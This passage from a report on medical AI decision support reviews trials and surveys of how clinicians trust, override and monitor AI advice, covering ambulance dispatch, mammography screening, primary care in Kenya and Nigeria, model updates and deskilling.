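The reminders are promising, and they fit the idea that clinicians need help at the moment of decision more than a warning beforehand. But each group had only 24 physicians, and Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so we can't tell whether the reminders improved the physicians' judgement or simply led them to adopt more of an accurate AI's answers. The "shared" and "dynamic" groups also changed their diagnoses at similar rates but ended 22 points apart, which is odd. They may have changed different answers, or chance may have exaggerated the gap. The statements had no legal force, so we can't use the experiment to predict the effect of a real change in liability.

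Focusing on disagreements would at least make oversight feasible. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 scans in a shift, at three minutes each, before seeing the AI's results. Rereading every scan would add three hours, while rereading only the six on which the AI disagrees would add 18 minutes. This would not catch abnormalities that both the radiologist and the AI missed, so another reader would have to check a sample of the scans on which they agreed.

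### What colleagues think

Clinicians who use AI also risk their reputation. Yang and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to assess a physician who recommends a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The physician decides without generative AI in one version, uses it as the main decision aid in another, and uses it only to verify the decision in a third.

| Use of AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Overall competence (1–7) | Patient's healthcare experience (1–5) |
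|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main aid | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

The recommendation was the same every time. The participants also rated AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7) and a version customised for their institution as more useful (4.96), so they could approve of the tool and still think less of a colleague who used it.

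Some of the penalty may apply to any outside help, since no version had the physician consult a guideline or a specialist. The survey invitation went to about 4,000 clinicians in August 2024. Those who answered may have had unusually strong views, and attitudes may have softened since then as AI has become more common. But a difference of more than two points is large, and it gives clinicians a reason to hide their use of AI. If they do, a colleague who takes over the patient won't know that a diagnosis came from a chatbot and needs checking.

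Clinicians seem to face opposite pressures from colleagues, who look down on relying on AI, and jurors, who punish rejecting its advice. Both judge clinicians less harshly when they make their own assessment first and then use AI to check it. This order therefore has social and legal advantages, even though its effect on accuracy is mixed. If a hospital makes it the normal procedure, individual clinicians also don't have to justify it.

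### Relying on institutions that offer little support

Clinicians who can't check a tool often assume that somebody else has checked it. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Participants largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but the clinicians reported limited legal, organisational and structural support for dealing with uncertainty or errors when they used AI.

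Clinicians can reasonably rely on a hospital's approval of a tool if the hospital has validated it and will help when something goes wrong. Otherwise, clinicians treat the approval as a guarantee, the hospital relies on them to catch errors, and nobody checks the advice. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the original study asked about information needs rather than accountability. But a hospital can find out fairly easily whether it has this problem by asking staff whom they would call about a wrong recommendation overnight.

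The groups also wanted different information. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output in their normal work. A hospital that gives staff only the vendor's accuracy figures may therefore believe it has supported them when they still don't know what to do with an output.

### What patients value in a clinician's presence

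Patients seem to prefer having a clinician involved. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, describes a survey experiment by Ana Bracic and colleagues in which 3,000 US adults chose between pairs of imaginary visits for a rash, all involving AI. The researchers randomly varied six features of the visits and estimated how much each feature changed the chance of a visit being chosen.

| Feature of the visit | Change in probability of choosing it |
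|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | About +33 points |
| AI as good as a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | About +25 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | About +19 |
| A clinician present, instead of AI alone | +18 |
| Training data that represent the US population, instead of no information | About +12 |
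| FDA approval, instead of none | About +11 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, instead of none | About +11 |
| Certification by the local hospital, instead of none | About +8 |

MacKenzie (2026), in *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*, puts the figure for a clinician's presence at 18.4%. Having a clinician present mattered to participants about as much as improving the AI from below a general practitioner's level to matching it. They may have expected the clinician to catch mistakes, since the study concerned clinicians who can review, change or reject the AI's recommendations. If a clinician approves every output without looking, patients don't get the safeguard they chose the visit for.

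The participants also valued local certification least, although a hospital's own validation can be better evidence of how the tool will perform on its patients than a distant institution's approval. Hospitals could explain this to patients. The survey can't show how patients would choose when seriously ill, or when nobody tells them that AI is involved.

Telling patients that an AI disagreed with their doctor may also lower their opinion of the doctor. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) describes an experiment in which people thought a simulated doctor was lazier and less certain when an AI disagreed. The "doctor" was an LLM and the subject was stress management, so the result is only a reason to test how patients react when told of a disagreement. It doesn't justify hiding a disagreement that matters to their treatment.

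### What to put in writing before launch

**Who may override the advice?** The hospital should name the roles that may reject a recommendation, using its map of the care system, and state what happens next. Its policy should specify whether a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert may dismiss it or must call a physician. It should also cover what happens when a nurse suspects sepsis but no alert has sounded. Nobody should need permission to depart from the advice in an emergency, and a short reason written afterwards should be enough.

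A senior clinician who was not involved in the decisions should review a sample of cases in which the clinician and the AI disagreed, together with some in which they agreed. The reviewer should judge whether each decision was reasonable given what the clinician knew at the time. One of the ten physicians interviewed about legal concerns feared that a record of accepting or rejecting AI advice could affect their liability. The hospital should therefore ask its lawyers whether a court could obtain these records, and tell staff the answer before asking them for candid explanations. It can loosen oversight in stages later if monitoring supports this.

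**Who answers for errors?** A hospital's policy could reasonably hold clinicians responsible for their judgement, the hospital for local validation, alert thresholds, staffing and any requirement to use the tool, and the vendor for defects, undisclosed limits and unannounced changes. The policy should also name someone at the hospital who can switch the tool off and whom staff can reach at any hour. It can't bind a court or take away an injured patient's rights, but the hospital can check that its contract and insurance match the policy, and refuse a clause that makes it pay for the vendor's mistakes.

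Patients should be told what the AI does, how well it has performed on local patients, whether a clinician checks its output, and whom to ask for a second opinion. The patient leaflet should include "A doctor reviews every result" only if the rota gives a doctor time to do it. The hospital's policy should also specify who will tell a patient or family when AI advice contributed to harm, and how soon.

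## Testing whether the advice improves care

A hospital that tells patients how accurate a tool is should also be able to tell them whether it improves their care. Accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Advice helps a patient only if all of the following are true:

- The advice differs from what the clinician was going to do.
- The advice is right.
- The clinician follows it.
- The change alters what happens to the patient.

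Clinicians' trust mainly affects whether they follow AI advice. Trust can't help the patient if the advice repeats the clinician's plan or the patient would have recovered anyway. Advice is more likely to help in unfamiliar cases. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), physicians kept their original plan after AI advice in 22.1% of primary care cases, but in only 7.5% of specialist cases. In the specialist cases, their adherence to guidelines rose from 30.2% to 60.4%.

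### How much benefit to expect

Suppose an AI reviews clinicians' plans for 1,000 patients. It proposes corrections to 50 wrong plans but also challenges 20 correct ones.

| | Wrong plans the AI could correct | Right plans the AI challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 20 |
| Clinician changes the plan | 20 (40%) | 4 (20%) |
| Change affects the outcome | 2 patients better off (10%) | 0.4 patients worse off (10%) |

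The net benefit is 1.6 patients per 1,000. The figures are invented, but 40% is a realistic rate for adopting corrections. The junior specialists in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* adopted 35% to 47% of them. The share of corrections that change the outcome is harder to estimate and varies greatly between a clinic that treats colds and an intensive care unit.

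If clinicians had perfectly calibrated trust, they would adopt all 50 corrections and keep all 20 right plans, and five patients per 1,000 would benefit. Better calibration could triple the benefit in this example, but 995 patients would still see no difference. With imperfect trust, the balance also depends on how often a wrong change harms the patient. If abandoning a right plan harmed half of the patients affected instead of 10%, the harm would cancel the benefit.

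Few trials are large enough to detect such a small effect. Suppose 20 patients in 1,000 do badly without the AI and 18.4 do badly with it. A trial would need about 115,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial with about 9,300 patients in total would have less than a 10% chance. A trial that finds no significant difference in outcomes may therefore have missed a real benefit. Researchers can learn more by also recording whether the advice was right and whether clinicians followed it.

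### AI Consult in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the version of Penda Health's AI Consult that checks clinicians' work in the background. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. Neither the patients nor the callers knew which officers had the tool.

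The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. But after adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

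The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw an officer without it. At another, the figures were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the first clinic for unrelated reasons, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

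The trial did not show that AI Consult reduced treatment failure. A large effect is unlikely, because Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. A benefit of 1.6 patients per 1,000, as in the invented example, would be well within the plausible range.

Independent family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the AI and considered 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, this suggests that under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance, although officers may sometimes have known something not in the record.

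The reviewers also rated 2,000 patient records. Officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* may overstate this result by presenting it as better decision-making, because the reviewers judged what officers had written, and officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes.

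Specific decisions improved less. The trial found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, unnecessary malaria drugs, treatment for high blood pressure or referrals for malnutrition. Some of these comparisons were too small to be informative. Only 59 patients received malaria drugs, for example. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the LLM.

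A better decision may not change a patient's outcome within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many people visit primary care with conditions that get better without treatment. Treating high blood pressure can prevent a stroke years later, but a 14-day follow-up would miss that. Hospital admissions and deaths matter more, but they are so rare in primary care that detecting a modest effect on them could take more than 100,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues decided not to extend the trial to that size.

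AI Consult used GPT-4o. Newer models would probably give better advice, but they might add little unless clinicians also followed more of it, because the reviewers already approved of more than nine in ten red alerts.

### Choosing who gets the ambulance

Ambulance dispatchers make a decision that is easier to score. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the MADLAD trial at two Swedish dispatch centres. The trial covered 1,245 occasions when at least two low-priority patients were waiting for the same ambulance. On a randomly chosen half of these occasions, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk.

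The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which combines vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. Ambulance crews usually took these measurements when they reached the patient. If patients had the same score, either choice counted as correct, so random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time.

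Dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). When the software didn't show its mark, it still recorded which patient it would have marked. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to that patient 54.0% of the time without seeing the mark and 80.9% of the time when they saw it. The mark changed about 27 choices in 100, for a net gain of about six correct ones. Most of the other changes cancelled each other out or made no difference because the patients had equal scores.

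In an unplanned analysis, Spangler and colleagues estimated that dispatchers would have chosen correctly 72.2% of the time if they had always followed the tool. The dispatchers departed from its advice 19.1% of the time, and their overall accuracy was 3.9 percentage points lower than that estimate. When they departed from the advice, they must therefore have been correct about 20 points less often than the tool. This looks like under-reliance, although some dispatchers may have had good reasons to disagree, because NEWS doesn't measure everything that matters, such as severe pain.

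The mark was red when the tool was more confident and orange when it was less so. The tool's choice was correct 78.5% of the time when the mark was red and 67.4% when it was orange, but dispatchers followed the choice at almost the same rate (81.7% and 80.3%). This suggests that hospitals may not be able to rely on a confidence score alone to calibrate trust.

The overall result is fragile. The researchers stopped before reaching their target of 1,500 occasions because the trial had to go into a doctoral thesis. They also estimated some missing vital signs, and they acknowledge that repeating this step with different random numbers can change whether the result is significant. There were more occasions with the tool (660) than without it (585), possibly because some dispatchers repeated the request when the mark didn't appear. The trial also wasn't designed to show whether patients recovered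 better when the ambulance reached the sickest person first.

### An accurate score that changed one plan

The MARS-ED trial in Maastricht, the Netherlands, tested a score called RISKINDEX, which uses age, sex and routine blood tests to predict whether an emergency patient will die within 31 days. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), the score had an AUROC of 0.84, better than the 0.73 to 0.76 for physicians' own impressions, which varied with the question they answered. Yet physicians who saw the score changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients.

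The group whose physicians saw the RISKINDEX score and the comparison group each had 45 deaths. These figures can't show whether acting on the score would save lives, because almost nobody acted on it. For the same reason, there would have been little effect to detect even in a much larger trial.

The score often gave physicians new information. It was higher than they expected for 26.6% of patients and lower for 24.6%. One possible reason they didn't act on it is that a risk of death doesn't show which treatment to give. A frail patient may have a high risk and already be getting the right care.

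The score may also have arrived too late. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) specified that physicians would complete their assessment first. A researcher would then show them the score and ask whether they wanted to change the plan because of it. This order protects independent judgement, but it also means physicians must reconsider a decision in front of someone else.

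*The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, an experiment with written cases, gives some support to the second explanation. Physicians recommended palliative care for 94.1% of patients with a poor prognosis but only 43.1% of those with a good one, so prognosis mattered to this decision. After seeing a predicted risk of death, they changed only 0.7% of their recommendations. They may have been unwilling to revise their first answers, or the predictions may have agreed with what they already thought. A trial could help distinguish between these explanations by showing the predicted risk to a randomly chosen half of the physicians before they make a plan.

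### When reviewers disagree about the benefit

In Kenya, reviewers judged the advice and the care from written records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers were on-site physicians who had examined the patients themselves. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a plan for each and then revised it after feedback from an LLM. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, and later rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which was the revised one.

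The feedback changed the prescriptions in 54% of cases, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. Health workers said it helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and 17 of the 19 who answered a final survey said they trusted the LLM's advice.

The physicians saw much less improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only about one percentage point lower in the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans with a missing medication fell from about 38% to 36%, but health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered unlikely to be useful.

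The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. The LLM's feedback led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests, of which only one was positive. Testing the same number of symptomatic patients at random would have found about three positives. The feedback also led health workers to remove 30 unnecessary malaria tests and one that would have been positive. In that case, the feedback was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

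Abaluck and colleagues compared each of the LLM's recommendations with the on-site physician's plan. The LLM recommended about 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Their published averages show how often health workers followed each kind of recommendation.

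| Recommendation | Followed when it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the health workers did little to filter out unhelpful recommendations. This is true overall and for tests, but the workers were noticeably more selective about prescriptions and advice for patients. This doesn't show in the overall figures because most of the unhelpful recommendations concerned tests and prescriptions, which the workers followed most often. The percentages are approximate because an LLM, GPT-5, classified the recommendations.

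The physicians' plans are also an imperfect standard. Like the health workers, the physicians failed to order a test for most of the patients whose blood later showed anaemia. The patients were also harder to treat than those the health workers usually saw, and the health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of them to a physician.

Academic physicians who read the records of 59 of these patients found errors in 63% of the original plans. By their assessment, the LLM's feedback reduced this by about 16 percentage points. The on-site physicians saw a statistically insignificant fall of less than four points for the same patients. The disagreement seemed to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, while the on-site physicians may have known that a patient who had come about something else was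 unlikely to take the extra drugs.

This disagreement matters for the Kenyan trial because, if an LLM makes notes look more complete, reviewers who see only the notes may overestimate the improvement in care. A more detailed note also can't make up for a symptom that nobody asked about. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its recommendations for tests improved slightly, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

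### Success in breast cancer screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden had a better result. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

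Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. That 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers concluded that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure, because even an 18% increase is within the 20% they had decided in advance to accept.

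The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Even if AI did not reduce interval cancers, the reduced workload would be a substantial benefit where breast radiologists are scarce.

The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The trial hasn't shown how many cancers belong to each group or whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

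There were about 1.4 extra detections per 1,000 women, similar to the net benefit in the invented example. The trial could detect such a small difference because it was more than ten times as large as the one in Kenya and measured an outcome closely tied to the advice. A suspicious mammogram also has a clear next step, which is more tests that usually show whether the woman has cancer. Part of the benefit did not depend on persuading anyone, because the AI selected which mammograms a second radiologist would read.

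The result is compatible with Taib and colleagues' experiment, in which readers missed more cancers when the AI failed to mark them. Radiologists in MASAI may also have missed cancers this way, but if so, the additional cancers they found with AI outweighed those misses.

Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast when they reviewed 54 randomized trials in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*. In the 17 trials of AI that recognises patterns, for example in images, the AI consistently improved diagnostic accuracy. The 15 trials of prediction and decision support had mixed results that depended on how well the tool fitted into the work. The review classified 40 of the 54 trials (74%) as positive, but that isn't the success rate of advice to clinicians, because the other 22 trials tested conversational or adaptive tools, many of which helped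 patients manage their own conditions.

### Clinician, AI or both?

Most trials compare clinicians who have AI advice with clinicians who don't. This shows whether the advice helps, but not whether the clinician improves on the AI. For that, researchers also need to know how well the AI would have done alone.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments used older AI, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of current models, but several studies described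 earlier in this report show the same pattern.

| Study and task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues (2026), written cases | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |
| Chanda and colleagues (2026), dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Spangler and colleagues (2026), ambulance choices | 62.5% | 72.2% | 68.3% |
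| Sivaraman and colleagues (2026), difficult sepsis cases, one recommendation | 47.1% | 31.8% | 56.3% |

In the first four rows, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the AI alone. In Goh and colleagues' trial, they gained only 2 of the 18 percentage points they could have gained by matching the AI. In the three newer studies, they gained roughly 45% to 70% of the possible improvement. The calculation for Everett and colleagues' trial uses the 90% that their abstract gives for the AI alone rather than its average score of 87%. In the sepsis experiment, by contrast, physicians with AI did better than either alone, though not significantly better than physicians without it.

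Other recent studies broadly agree. *RareLens* (2026) describes an LLM for rare diseases that substantially improved physicians' performance, though physicians using it still did worse than the model alone. Medical Economics quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that meta-analyses from that year found clinicians with LLMs did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, but that results varied widely between studies and the risk of publication bias was substantial.

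Some comparisons are too imprecise to show whether physicians with AI do better than the AI alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the odds of success were 1.24 times as high for physicians with AI as for the AI alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44. Everett and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two.

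The 2026 evidence therefore suggests that when a model outperforms clinicians, their involvement still often lowers its score, but by less than in 2024. The studies used different tasks and systems, so this may not be a real trend. Radiology may be an exception, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists, according to a summary by epocrates. MASAI can't show whether AI alone would beat them, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

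An AI's higher score on written cases doesn't by itself justify removing the clinician. For a written case, someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include, and in Nigeria the LLM made many unhelpful recommendations even when given a physician's description of the patient. The scoring can also favour AI. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* acknowledges that its scoring penalised omissions more than extra tests or referrals. An AI that lists everything can therefore outscore a physician who writes a short plan and sets priorities.

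The ambulance trial is stronger evidence, because the tool had only the information available during real calls and the researchers scored its choices against later measurements. Spangler and colleagues also estimated the result of a compromise in which dispatchers follow the tool when it is confident and decide for themselves when it is not. The combined choices would have been correct 71.8% of the time, almost the same as always following the tool. Dispatchers could therefore keep control of the half of decisions where the tool was uncertain, with little loss of accuracy.

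### Planning a trial in one hospital

A hospital can use its silent trial to estimate whether a tool could help enough patients to justify a larger test. At the University of Michigan, the first Epic sepsis model could have helped 183 patients, or about 4.8 per 1,000 hospitalisations. If staff had acted on 40% of the alerts about these patients, and one in ten of those treated earlier had benefited, about one hospitalisation in 5,000 would have gone better. A trial at a single hospital could not detect an effect that small. The hospital would do better to choose a more accurate tool or join a trial with many other hospitals.

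If the possible benefit is larger, the hospital can show the alert for a random half of patients and store it without showing it for the others. As in the ambulance trial, the hospital can then compare clinicians alone, the AI alone and clinicians with AI. But the same staff treat both groups, so they may learn from the alerts and become more watchful with everyone. Randomizing whole wards or clinicians reduces this problem but requires more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar results.

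The main outcome should matter to patients and be affected directly enough by the advice for the trial to detect a change. Time to antibiotics is a reasonable choice for patients who turn out to have sepsis. If it were measured for all patients with an alert, the results would look better when staff gave antibiotics to people who didn't need them. The hospital should also count unnecessary courses of antibiotics, and have reviewers decide who had sepsis without knowing whether staff saw the alert.

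## Monitoring trust and reliance after launch

A trial tests one version of a tool with one group of staff and patients over a few months. The tool, staff and patients later change, so clinicians who learned when to follow the advice can end up trusting it too much or too little.

Suppose a hospital's sepsis alert is right 25% of the time at launch. If the hospital then opens a cancer ward, the alert will cover more of the complicated patients on whom such models perform poorly. If the laboratory starts reporting lactate in different units, the model may process every lactate result incorrectly. The vendor may also replace the model. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, more than a third of those receiving alerts after two years will have missed the original training. Staff who stay form habits, and a nurse who opened the chart after every alert in the first month may do so only occasionally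 a year later.

Research on clinical AI seldom follows tools after launch. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that plans for detecting changes in performance were generally weak. Only two of the 20 studies with real-world evaluations assessed a tool after its introduction. Of the 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, only six reported how often clinicians used the tool, and only four reported how often they overrode its alerts.

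### Falling use in an emergency department

Physicians' use of an AI tool can change within weeks. In a four-week trial of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several LLMs, use fell from 68% to 30%. The trial covered 1,138 patients in a busy emergency department with two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Use fell even though expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and the researchers detected no adverse events. The trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, and *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results.

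Use also fell during a shift. Each additional hour lowered the odds that a physician would open the tool by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). A physician who opened it for 70% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 39% after four hours and 14% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue. That is plausible, but the department may also fill up during a shift, and physicians near the end of one may be finishing with patients whose main decisions are already made. Fatigue also doesn't readily explain the decline over four weeks, because physicians normally rest between shifts. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learned which questions the tool could help with. They had about three times the odds of using it for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing when to use it.

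The physicians may also have had little to gain from opening SHAKED. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers could check whether the physicians were under-relying on SHAKED by running it silently for patients when nobody opened it and counting how often it would have corrected a mistake. If such cases were rare, the fall in use was mostly harmless.

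At Penda Health in Kenya, use of the first version of AI Consult rose, but *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports large differences between the 16 clinics. In July 2024, use ranged from 29% of consultations at one clinic to 54% at another. By September, it had reached 81% at the clinic that used it most, but only 41% at one of the slowest to take it up. All the clinics had the same software, so something else was limiting use at some of them, and a network-wide average would have hidden the problem. A hospital should track use by team and by hour of the shift, and ask staff why use has fallen before assuming that they have lost trust or need more training.

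### When an update moves the errors

An update that makes an AI more accurate overall can still lead to worse decisions if it introduces errors in cases where people have learned to trust the AI. Gagan Bansal and colleagues described this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), based on experiments in which people learned from experience when to follow a simulated AI.

In an invented example, a tool advises on 80 adults and 20 children. The old version is right about every adult and wrong about every child. Clinicians have noticed, so they follow it for adults and use their own judgement for children, which is right 70% of the time. The new version is right about every child but wrong about ten adults on dialysis.

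| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, once clinicians know its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Clinicians' decisions correct | 94 | 84 | 97 |

The last column assumes that clinicians are also right about 70% of the dialysis patients. If they keep their old habits, they follow the tool's ten new errors and gain nothing from its improvement in children. A clinician who had always followed the tool would have improved from 80 correct decisions to 90. The update therefore most harms the clinicians whose trust was best calibrated.

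Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 70 of 80, or 87.5%. Developers can raise this share by penalising new errors during training, but this usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The lost accuracy would not be worthwhile if clinicians had never worked out where the old version failed, and Vinas and colleagues' experiments suggest that many would not have.

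A hospital can compare the old and new versions itself by running both on the same past cases before it switches. The most useful result for staff is a list of the cases that only the old version got right. If these are mostly dialysis patients, a sentence on the screen can warn clinicians that the new version makes new errors in this group. A hospital can't make this comparison when a clinician uses a public chatbot, because the company may change the model at any time and the hospital won't have a record of past answers.

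### Loss of skill

Clinicians can catch a tool's errors only while they can still do the task without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, is the most discussed evidence that they may lose this ability. They studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps during colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres then performed examinations with or without AI, depending on the date.

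Budzyń and colleagues compared only the examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period. The doctors were experienced, so a failure to learn the skill in the first place does not explain the drop.

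The study's main weakness is its before-and-after design. It had no similar centres that continued without AI, so anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed. For example, the centres' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and hurried or tired doctors may find fewer adenomas. The results with AI support this objection, because doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. Either the doctors lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the second period differed in some other way.

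Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have grown used to software that drew their attention to polyps, and searched less actively when it was off. Patients would be harmed either way, but the remedies differ. A lapse in attention might disappear after a few days without AI, whereas lost skill would need practice. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by withdrawing the AI for several weeks and measuring how quickly detection recovers. To rule out changes in workload as the cause, they would also need to introduce AI at randomly chosen centres first and at the others later.

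People can also learn a tool's mistakes, as the participants in Vicente and Matute's experiment did. They then miss the same kind of case as the tool and cannot catch its errors, whereas people who have lost skill miss cases at random.

A hospital can watch for both problems by running some sessions without AI and comparing their results over time. It would need about 800 of these colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%. That is feasible for a large department but not for judging one doctor. If the AI does find more adenomas, patients examined without it lose that benefit. Where that loss is large, staff could practise on stored images instead, although they may search more carefully when they know it's a test.

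### How a steady acceptance rate can mislead

Many hospitals could easily monitor how often clinicians accept a tool's advice. In an invented example, a tool makes 1,000 recommendations every month and clinicians accept 900 of them.

| | At launch | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 920 | 800 |
| Accepted | 874 (95%) | 760 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations | 80 | 200 |
| Accepted | 26 (33%) | 140 (70%) |
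| All recommendations accepted | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

The dashboard shows a 90% acceptance rate in both months, but the tool's accuracy has fallen from 92% to 80%, and clinicians now follow more than five times as many wrong recommendations. The tool may have started to fail in a way they don't recognise, or they may have stopped checking.

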